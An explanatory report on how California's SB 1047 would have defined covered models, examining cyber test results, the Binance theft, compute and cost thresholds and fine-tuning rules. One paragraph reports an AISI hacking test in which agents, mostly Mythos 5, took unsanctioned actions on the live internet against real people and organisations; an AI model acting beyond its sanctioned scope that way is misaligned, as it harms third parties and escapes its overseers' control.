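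AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted weakness, which testers usually include for the attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the designers had modelled likely threats to the network and had its security design reviewed.

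In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are few, but a model with a 75 percent chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 only about 3 percent of the time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports a time of five hours.

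The conditions favoured the models in some ways. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also ran them without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. In OpenAI's own tests, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get around those safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

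Running the models without safeguards was the right method for SB 1047's original hazard test, because the definition counted what a model could do after experts had modified it. The comparison clause would have been easier to satisfy here than in biology. Even if the bill had counted GPT-5.6 Sol among the tools an attacker already had, the new models still made a difference, because the attack always failed with Sol and always worked with them. A skilled human team might also have broken in, but it would almost certainly have cost more than $168.

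Predicting $500 million of damage to real infrastructure from a result on a simulated company still requires an estimate. But a developer could hardly have ruled out a hazardous capability after such a result, and AISI considered the result support for OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models.

On this evidence, the critics were right about the models that immediately followed the debate but wrong about those that came a little over two years later. The forecast of "within years, rather than decades" was accurate for the capability. The prediction that the mistake would be evident within a year was too early for cyberattacks, but by the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that some of their models could give dangerous biological help.

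The idea of models acting on their own is also less speculative than it was. On 28 July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge that involved the software platform GitHub, and ran it 122 times. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI urged caution in interpreting them, and they were far smaller in scale than the harms in the bill's autonomous-crime category.

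### Software flaws and real attacks

Outside the laboratory, AI's effects first showed in the number of software flaws that people found and fixed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double that for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 percent.

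If the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at 1.4 percent while the total more than doubled to 100,000, they exploited 1,400 flaws, up from fewer than 700 the year before. The number of attacks did not necessarily double, because attackers may use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands.

British officials were watching for a rise in attacks but at first saw none to match the rise in repairs. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported this in September, and *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software that lets AI agents do the hacking.

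By late 2026 some harm had occurred, but it is less clear that the most advanced models had made it significantly easier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI added speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost.

That finding could support either side under SB 1047's comparison clause. An attack that becomes much cheaper is easier to cause in an ordinary sense, and the bill let related incidents count together toward $500 million. But the NCSC attributed the rise largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. Any of those open models below the bill's thresholds would have been part of the baseline, so a developer could have argued that its own,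 larger model added little for these attackers.

Warnings about critical infrastructure still concerned the future. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast that attackers would use AI against it within two years. Like Wiener's, this was a prediction, but far more test results supported it than anyone had in 2024.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Randall (2026), in *Binance hack*, called it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history and identified TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, as the suspected attackers. Binance's investigation found that the intrusion had lasted for months. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used a tampered download for software developers, a fake recruitment process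 and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its funds.

The theft far exceeds the bill's $500 million minimum. About $3 billion of the money was soon frozen, according to Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected* (2026), but the remainder is still more than six times the minimum. Binance had replenished 98 percent of the affected tokens by 31 October, which would spare its customers but not undo the loss.

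The rest of the definition is harder to satisfy. The cyberattack category required an attack on critical infrastructure. Wiener's example in his letter to Lofgren was an attack that shut down the banking system, and a single cryptocurrency exchange is far smaller. The autonomous-crime category also fits poorly, because people appear to have planned and directed the operation. The Attorney General's best chance would have been to argue under the catch-all that handing billions of dollars to North Korea was a grave harm to public security.

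Even if the theft was on the list, the bill would have reached Binance's tool only if the model behind it was a covered model. Under the February text, the theft would also have had to be significantly more difficult without such a model. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal doubted that AI had contributed much, arguing that the hijacked tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. The attackers had already fooled employees with a false download and sham job interviews, so they might well have found another way to reach the wallet engineers, though perhaps a slower one.

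The final text would have been stricter still, because it required the developer to have caused or materially enabled the harm. The tool seems to have helped the hackers mainly because it could reach parts of Binance's systems that they could not. A developer testing the same model before release could not have known what access Binance would later give it. Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications fits this case better than the bill's approach does, because Binance was the company in a position to find the danger.

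## The compute threshold of 10^26 operations

Under SB 1047, a model's dangers mattered only if the model met the coverage test, and every version of that test used the figure of 10^26 operations. Compute has a practical advantage over hazardous capability as a legal test. A company has to reserve chips and money before it trains a large model, so it knows roughly how many operations the training will take, but it can find out what the model can do only after training.

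### How to count the operations

Training takes about six operations for each weight in the model on each token of text, so multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives a good estimate of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.8×10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure in its mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

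Another method multiplies the number of chips by the speed they actually reach and the length of training. Epoch AI used information about hardware and training time to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1×10^25 operations.

A developer can use either method with its own records. Outsiders often lack the figures, in which case Epoch AI has to infer training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times too high.

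Errors of that size matter near a threshold. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with weapons. Epoch AI estimated that its training probably took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations. That range includes 10^26, so nobody outside Anthropic could have told from it whether SB 1047 would have covered the model.

The bill also didn't specify whether the computing power used to train a model included failed runs, smaller experiments or the work of another model that generated training data. Epoch AI normally counts only the final training run. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) concluded that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 on this measure, but probably more with experiments included. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that it is unclear how to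 measure compute for different types of system.

Some descriptions of the bill, including Inside Global Tech's, give the threshold in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. SB 1047 instead counted the total number of operations used to train a model.

### The origin of the figure

The threshold came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Foley & Lardner explained. The Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that Wiener had used the same threshold. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no equivalent, which is one reason the bill would not have covered a small model trained on pathogen data.

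Wiener justified the figure to the committee by pointing out that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. Because average performance rises with training compute, a model trained with ten times as much compute would go beyond anything developers had experience testing, so it was prudent to start testing there. This argument assumes only that developers know much less about models above 10^26 operations than about those below, not that danger begins at that point.

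The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly described covered models as using roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing model. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest a smaller gap, with GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, at half. Both estimates are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, the legislature had less time than it thought before the first covered models arrived.

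Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the training compute of leading language models doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold gap would close in about 17 months and a twofold gap in about five. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first known model above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a year after Wiener introduced the bill.

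### The benchmark-equivalence clause

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a model could become as capable as the ones Wiener had in mind and still fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the benchmark-equivalence clause was meant to keep the bill covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm as training became more efficient.

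In February the clause contained a second criterion, which covered any model that scored below "the relevant threshold" on one benchmark but had "similar general capability". Ball called this baffling because the bill did not define the threshold or state what the capability had to be similar to. Ball thought it might just be sloppy drafting, but feared that someone could apply it to every general-purpose model. The March amendments removed the criterion.

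SB 1047 referred only to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models, and the Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which ones qualified. The choice can change the result. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A developer close to the performance threshold could have chosen whichever benchmarks suited it and reasonably defended the choice.

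The clause also compared new models with one that probably never existed, a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Grok-3, the first model above that threshold that Epoch AI knows of, came out in 2025. A developer would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model would have scored. That score would have depended on how well the model's developer had used the compute, because two companies with the same amount of compute can produce models of very different quality.

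Ball's main complaint was that the clause would cover startups. Open-weight developers compete largely on efficiency, and by early 2024 they were matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with models that had a small fraction as many weights. Supporters had defended the threshold as affecting only rich companies, but the clause would extend it to poorer ones as soon as they caught up.

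Ball was right about coverage, but covered developers did not always face the full duties. Mowshowitz pointed out that a developer could claim the limited duty exemption by showing that its model was weaker than an exempt one. A startup some way behind the leading companies would usually have needed a certification rather than a safety protocol. It would have faced the full duties if models at its level were dangerous, and then a small budget would have been a poor reason to excuse it.

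The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected more broadly that the definition equated size with risk, and so covered harmless large models while missing small malicious ones. The coalition also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. That was a good argument against using 10^26 operations alone, but the benchmark-equivalence clause was an attempt to keep the definition from becoming obsolete.

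### How quickly the equivalent threshold would have fallen

If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls threefold every year, performance that required 10^26 operations in 2024 would require about 3.3×10^25 after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two. In general, if the compute requirement falls by a factor of E each year, the equivalent threshold after t years is 10^26 divided by E^t.

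The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on 231 models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho compares the available studies and gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho's estimate includes improvements made after the initial training, which the older figure left out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.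 The study tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Its 60-fold figure is a weighted average, and Ho reports a median of 16-fold from the same study.

The table applies these rates to the 2024 standard.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Equivalent of 10^26 after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 |
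| Threefold (older estimate) | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 2×10^24 | 4×10^22 |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 600. Developers publish little about their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before researchers can use them to follow a long trend. Small samples can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treating that as one month's progress would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of more than 200 million a year.

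The yearly factor may also differ between small and large models. Ho describes a study in which the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If the gains from other improvements also grow with scale, researchers cannot safely apply a rate measured on small models to models near the threshold.

The strength of Ball's complaint depends on these numbers. Training with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in mid-2024. Even without cheaper chips, the clause would have covered models costing about $11 million by 2026 if there were a threefold reduction each year, or about $1 million if the reduction were tenfold. Either rate would have extended the clause well beyond the largest companies, and the higher one could have extended it to small startups.

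Mowshowitz observed that after the legislature deleted the clause on 5 June, the law would become weaker as training improved, where previously it would have become stricter. At the threefold yearly rate, a model trained in 2026 with just under 10^26 operations would perform like a 2024 model trained with 9×10^26, yet the bill would not cover it. At the tenfold rate, it would perform like a 2024 model trained with 10^28. But the deletion also gave developers a rule they could apply without choosing benchmarks or considering a hypothetical model.

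### Fine-tuning

Until 5 June the bill treated every modified copy of a model as a derivative, regardless of how much extra training it had received. A company could have trained an existing model for ten times as long as its original developer and still claimed the result was a derivative, which carried few duties. The original developer might then have been responsible for what was really another company's model. Mowshowitz considered this the biggest flaw in the earlier text.

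The amendments of that day set the limit for fine-tuning at 25 percent of the original compute. If a developer had used 2×10^26 operations, anyone who fine-tuned the model with more than 5×10^25 operations took over responsibility for the result. Mowshowitz noted that the bill also required a developer that allowed fine-tuning to give others enough information to work out whether they had exceeded the limit.

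On 20 June, a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations replaced this rule. It was simpler because people fine-tuning a model no longer needed to know how its developer had trained it. The two rules gave similar results for models just above the 10^26 threshold but diverged for larger ones. For a model the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 operations, responsibility would have transferred at 1.25×10^26 operations under the percentage rule, but at 3×10^25, or 6 percent of the original compute, under the fixed rule.

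The Assembly committee that proposed the fixed figure also doubted it. It compared the roughly 200,000 tokens that can begin to change a model's behaviour with the 13 trillion reportedly used to train GPT-4. The gap is even wider in operations. At GPT-4's rate of compute per token, one pass through 200,000 tokens takes about 3×10^17 operations. The bill's fine-tuning threshold, 3×10^25 operations, was almost 100 million times higher.

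Howard raised the same problem with Dolphin, a fine-tuned version of Qwen. Under the 25 percent rule, Qwen's original developer would have remained responsible for Dolphin's very different answers, even though others had fine-tuned it. Howard added that developers generally spend more than 99 percent of a model's training computation on the base model. On that estimate, hardly any ordinary fine-tuning would have reached either threshold.

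Whether the high threshold was a defect depends on what the rule was for. Mowshowitz saw the rule as a way to assign responsibility to whoever had done most of the work, and a high threshold suits that purpose. The committee was worried about safety, and the high threshold meant that an original developer had to anticipate almost everything others might do to its model. A much lower threshold would not have solved the problem, because an attacker could have become legally responsible for an open-weight model by training it a little further, which would have freed the company that published it from its duties.

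Proposals for international treaties, which try to prevent dangerous training altogether, have used much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. One of them, by Scher, would prohibit any post-training that used more than 10^23 operations, a three-hundredth of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25.

The 20 June rule also left a gap, because it applied only to people who fine-tuned a model already covered. Suppose one company trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and another fine-tuned it with the same amount. Together they would have used 1.8×10^26 operations, but neither company would have crossed a threshold alone, and the bill did not state whether to add the two amounts. Howard recommended counting the total compute of all the models in a finished system, including those that developers had fine-tuned or merged.

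### The power to revise the thresholds

The committee answered most of these doubts by letting a public body, the Frontier Model Division, change the numbers. The 20 June text required the division to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The new figures had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models most likely to enable critical harm. If the division missed the first deadline, the original figures would stay in force.

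The committee thought that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm, in which case the threshold should fall. It also thought the threshold should rise if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless, partly so that the division would not have to deal with too many of them. The committee hoped that evidence would show how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

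The division's power to lower the main compute threshold would have had little effect, because a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, and only the legislature could change that figure. At mid-2024 prices, training a model with 5×10^25 operations cost about $50 million, so the bill would not have covered such a model even if the division had halved the threshold. The committee recognised that new legislation might be necessary if cheap models became dangerous. Raising the threshold would still have narrowed the bill's coverage. Changing the fine-tuning threshold would have had an effect in either direction, at least until August, when the legislature added a minimum cost for fine-tuning as well.

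Unlike the benchmark-equivalence clause, regulation would have let officials consider evidence about danger as well as general performance. But they would have acted once a year, starting more than two years after the debate. By then, at Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, the compute needed for a given performance would have fallen more than a hundredfold.

### How many models have passed 10^26

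In 2024, the threshold was above the training compute of every known model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two publicly available models above 10^26 operations in April 2025, and about thirty above 10^25. It forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

The following month, Epoch AI forecast 10 such models by the beginning of 2026, around 30 by the beginning of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80. Epoch AI counted only notable models and treated versions built on the same training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

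These projections are hard to check because leading developers are secretive. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, although Epoch estimates that frontier compute grows fivefold a year. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers haven't published the figures.

If the estimate of about 30 models by the end of 2026 is right, the threshold still selects a small group, and a state office could probably have read that many safety protocols. Wiener chose the threshold to select models beyond everyone's experience, but it no longer does so, because several of the 30 would be old models that developers have tested for more than a year and newer ones have overtaken. Epoch AI warned that any law with a fixed compute threshold would have to cope with a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold over time.

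### Capable models with less compute

The evidence that training compute predicts danger is mixed. Anthropic's decisions in May 2025 fit the theory fairly well. The company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI tentatively estimates took 1.5×10^26 operations to train, and judged them unnecessary for Claude Sonnet 4, estimated at about 5×10^25.

OpenAI's models of the same year fit it less well. GPT-4.5 was very large, but OpenAI regarded it as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, according to Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times as large as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 operations, but OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

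SB 1047 might not have covered GPT-5, even though OpenAI treated the model as potentially dangerous and gave it a "High" rating for biological and chemical capability. Epoch AI's estimates leave it unclear whether GPT-5 would have met the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. If it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, the total would be about 10^26. But Epoch's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5, which used more compute than GPT-5, was only 6.4×10^25.

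The Chinese company DeepSeek went much further below the threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release and with less training compute. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula given earlier gives about 3.3×10^24 operations for V3, or a thirtieth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use many times that amount.

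That further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards successful answers. It helped produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's researchers found that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. With a gain of that size, a model trained with 10^25 operations would score about as well on them as an ordinary model trained with 10^26.

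Reasoning models also use much more compute while answering, which SB 1047 did not count. Two users can get different results from the same model if one pays for longer reasoning. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o1 and similar models from their scores because the scores partly reflect compute used after training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to stay under the threshold. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The usual method of counting ignores the operations that went into the larger model. A distilled model also would not have been a derivative under the 20 June text, which defined derivatives as copies of a covered model. The benchmark-equivalence clause might have missed it too, because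 from March that clause applied to a model if it was trained with enough compute to make high performance likely, and a distilled model performs well because of its data.

However, distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot explain how anyone first reaches a new level of capability. In Ho's example, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation can reproduce the best existing performance with less compute but cannot exceed it. Large training runs may therefore remain a good place to look for new dangers, even if smaller models soon reproduce them.

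### The argument over compute as a filter

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* treats compute as most useful for initially selecting models for closer examination. Training compute is measurable, known early, and related to general performance. A regulator who starts with it can ignore thousands of small models without testing them. Some of the selected models will be harmless, but the regulator can clear them after examining them.

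The case against compute is strongest when a law uses it as the measure of risk itself. The same paper, drawing on work by the research group Cohere For AI, points out that better data, optimisation and model design can increase capability without more compute. The Chamber's coalition added that a small model built for a harmful purpose may be more dangerous than a large general one. Compute can still be a useful filter, but for these reasons it will miss some dangerous models, and later tests won't catch them because nobody will apply those tests to them.

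Researchers have proposed "effective compute" as a partial remedy. It multiplies the number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some reference date, so 10^25 operations with methods ten times as efficient count as 10^26. The benchmark-equivalence clause measured the same thing indirectly. But the uncertainty in Ho's range would make any legal threshold based on effective compute uncertain too, and a developer could reasonably dispute whether its methods were three or thirty times as efficient as those of 2024.

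Choosing a number involves another trade-off, between caution and the burden on harmless models, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* takes from a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. A threshold of 10^26 operations, above the frontier at the time, would apply to models whose new capabilities are hard to predict. Some models at the 10^25 frontier may already be dangerous, so a threshold there is safer. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but would probably burden many harmless models. Researchers have not agreed on a number. Four of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* specify a limit above which training would be prohibited, and their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

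Before 20 June, SB 1047 used compute largely as defenders of compute thresholds recommend, because a developer could test a model above the threshold and claim an exemption if it was harmless. After the committee abolished the exemption, the accuracy of the threshold mattered more.

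## The $100 million cost threshold

From 5 June 2024, the text of SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Cloud providers rent out chips by the hour, so a developer could calculate the cost from market prices. The developer's figure applied as long as it was a reasonable assessment.

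The rule counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. It used the market price of that computing power rather than what the developer had paid. If a company could train a model for $60 million in its own data centre, but renting the same computing power would cost $110 million, the model would have met the cost threshold. If another company had signed a bad contract and paid $110 million for computing power with a market price of $90 million, its model would have been outside the bill.

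The amendments of 5 June based the civil penalty on the same market price, instead of the cost of developing the model excluding labour. Mowshowitz welcomed the change as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of arranging accounts so that even a hit appears to make no profit.

The 5 June text referred to prices "at the time of training", which was unclear for a run lasting several months. The Assembly committee's amendments of 20 June changed this to the start of training. A developer would then know the price before its first duties began, but it might still misjudge how much compute it would use. A company that planned a $95 million run and extended it to $105 million would cross the threshold after the pre-training duties were due. The definition had no separate rule for that case.

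From January 2026, the $100 million figure would have followed California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3 percent annual inflation, it would have reached $103 million in 2026 and about $116 million in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that any other change would require a new law.

### The purpose of the figure

Wiener added the cost threshold to reassure smaller developers. According to MultiState, critics had worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations, and that the benchmark-equivalence clause would extend the bill to smaller models as they improved. Wiener responded that the amended bill would focus on "well-resourced developers" of the most powerful models and leave startups free to innovate "without any new burdens".

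The limited duty exemption was already fairly lenient toward developers behind the frontier, but they had to understand it before they could claim it, and Mowshowitz complained that opponents kept misrepresenting it. The dollar figure was much easier to explain. A university lab with a $2 million computing budget could see at once that the bill would not cover its models. Mowshowitz thought nobody could now seriously claim that the bill regulated academics or small businesses.

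The threshold gave startups less protection from the bill's indirect effects. Many startups build on open-weight models that larger companies have trained. If SB 1047 had persuaded one of those companies to stop publishing its weights, startups would have lost access to the weights of its future models, even though the bill placed no duties on the startups themselves.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the $100 million figure as its first reason for calling the bill's requirements "not onerous". A company that can spend that much on one training run can presumably afford a safety protocol and an audit. This answers complaints about cost well, but it doesn't show that the company's model is dangerous.

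### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2024, can in theory perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It is slower in practice, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. If each chip reaches 40 percent of its peak, it performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations would therefore have been covered.

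The same chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, the run takes 35 million chip-hours and costs $70 million. The bill counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so both runs would have met the compute threshold, but the 8-bit run would have fallen below the cost threshold.

Better engineering could have had the same effect. If a company's chips reached 60 percent of their peak speed instead of 40, the 16-bit run would take 47 million chip-hours and cost $94 million. The bill would not have covered the resulting model, though it would have covered an identical one that cost $140 million to train.

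The bill did not explain how to convert operations into hours. A developer that assumed its chips would run at their theoretical peak would have calculated a cost of only $56 million. A court would probably have rejected that estimate as unreasonable, because training runs don't reach the peak. But a developer that had good reason to expect 60 percent of peak and achieved only 45 percent could have defended its original estimate, even though the run would have cost about $125 million.

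Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a rough estimate of the cost of 10^26 operations a few months before the June amendments. Mowshowitz cited it as $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. These figures are on opposite sides of the $100 million threshold, so the choice of chip could have decided whether the bill covered a model.

The bill also left open how to calculate the "average" price. In mid-October 2026, the rental price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, a preliminary figure based on 36 listings from 34 providers. The table uses these prices, and the $2 assumed above, to estimate the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed.

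| Price of an H100 per hour | Cost in 16-bit arithmetic | Cost in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed) | $140 million | $70 million |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $192 million | $96 million |
| $3.53 (advertised median, October 2026) | $248 million | $124 million |

In 8-bit arithmetic, the run costs less than $100 million at the transaction price and more at the advertised price. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would not have removed the problem, since $103 million also lies between the two results. A developer would presumably have chosen the transaction price, and could have argued that it was the better measure because customers had paid it. The 5 June text would have required the Frontier Model Division to publish, by July 2026, information on identifying covered models. That might have settled such questions, but the August amendments removed the division.

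### The cost of real models

The same method gives rough training costs for models whose training compute has been estimated by Epoch AI or can be calculated from their size and training data. The table shows what each model's final training run would cost using H100 chips at $2 an hour, not what each company spent.

| Model | Estimated operations | Cost in 16-bit arithmetic | Cost in 8-bit arithmetic | Above both thresholds? |
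|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | $5 million | $2 million | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | $29 million | $15 million | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | $53 million | $27 million | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | $90 million | $45 million | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | $210 million | $105 million | Yes, but narrowly in 8-bit |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | $700 million | $350 million | Yes |

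Claude Opus 4 is the hardest model to classify against the threshold, because Epoch AI's wide range for its training compute corresponds to a cost anywhere from $35 million in 8-bit arithmetic to $280 million in 16-bit.

The four cheapest models would have been outside the bill even without the cost threshold, because none reached 10^26 operations. At these prices, the cost threshold would have excluded only 8-bit runs between 10^26 and about 1.4×10^26 operations. Deleting the benchmark-equivalence clause on the same day probably removed more models from the bill at first. The cost threshold would have mattered more if computing power had become cheaper.

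### How cheaper computing raised the threshold

To be covered, a newly trained model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost threshold therefore made a difference only when 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. If they cost $50 million, for example, a model would need more than 2×10^26 operations to be covered, and at $25 million it would need more than 4×10^26.

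If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in mid-2024 and the price halved every two years, the effective threshold would double to about 2×10^26 by mid-2026 and reach 4×10^26 by mid-2028. Inflation of 3 percent a year would raise the 2028 figure to about 4.4×10^26. In this example, falling computing prices and rising consumer prices would both have narrowed the bill's coverage.

In June 2024, Mowshowitz expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year, and wrote that the 10^26 requirement was "effectively" dead. After the August amendments, he wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that he was "very confident" the price would be below $100 million by January 2027. He also presumed that 3×10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning, would cost less than $10 million by then.

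October 2026 prices for H100s only partly support this forecast. At the transaction price, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million in 8-bit arithmetic but almost twice that in 16-bit. The fine-tuning prediction looks too optimistic, because 3×10^25 operations cost about $29 million even in 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips may do the same work for less money, which could bring costs closer to Mowshowitz's forecast. Clark had expected Nvidia's B100 to cut costs much further.

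Rental prices also depend on supply and demand, so they may not fall steadily. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November 2026 that a sudden surplus was testing the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable. A surplus like that could have lowered a planned model's training cost enough to take it out of SB 1047's scope, without any change to the model. A shortage could have brought a model into scope, but only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Falling prices could raise the effective compute threshold indefinitely, but rising prices could not push it below 10^26 operations unless the state also lowered the compute figure.

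### Whether the weaker coverage mattered

Mowshowitz objected that cheaper computing and better training methods would together weaken the law each year, but he also gave the best defence of the $100 million threshold. He argued that the leading models would soon use far more computing power than $100 million could buy. A developer that spent only that much in 2026 would be behind another developer's larger model and could have claimed the limited duty exemption by comparison, so leaving it out of the bill would only save it a little paperwork.

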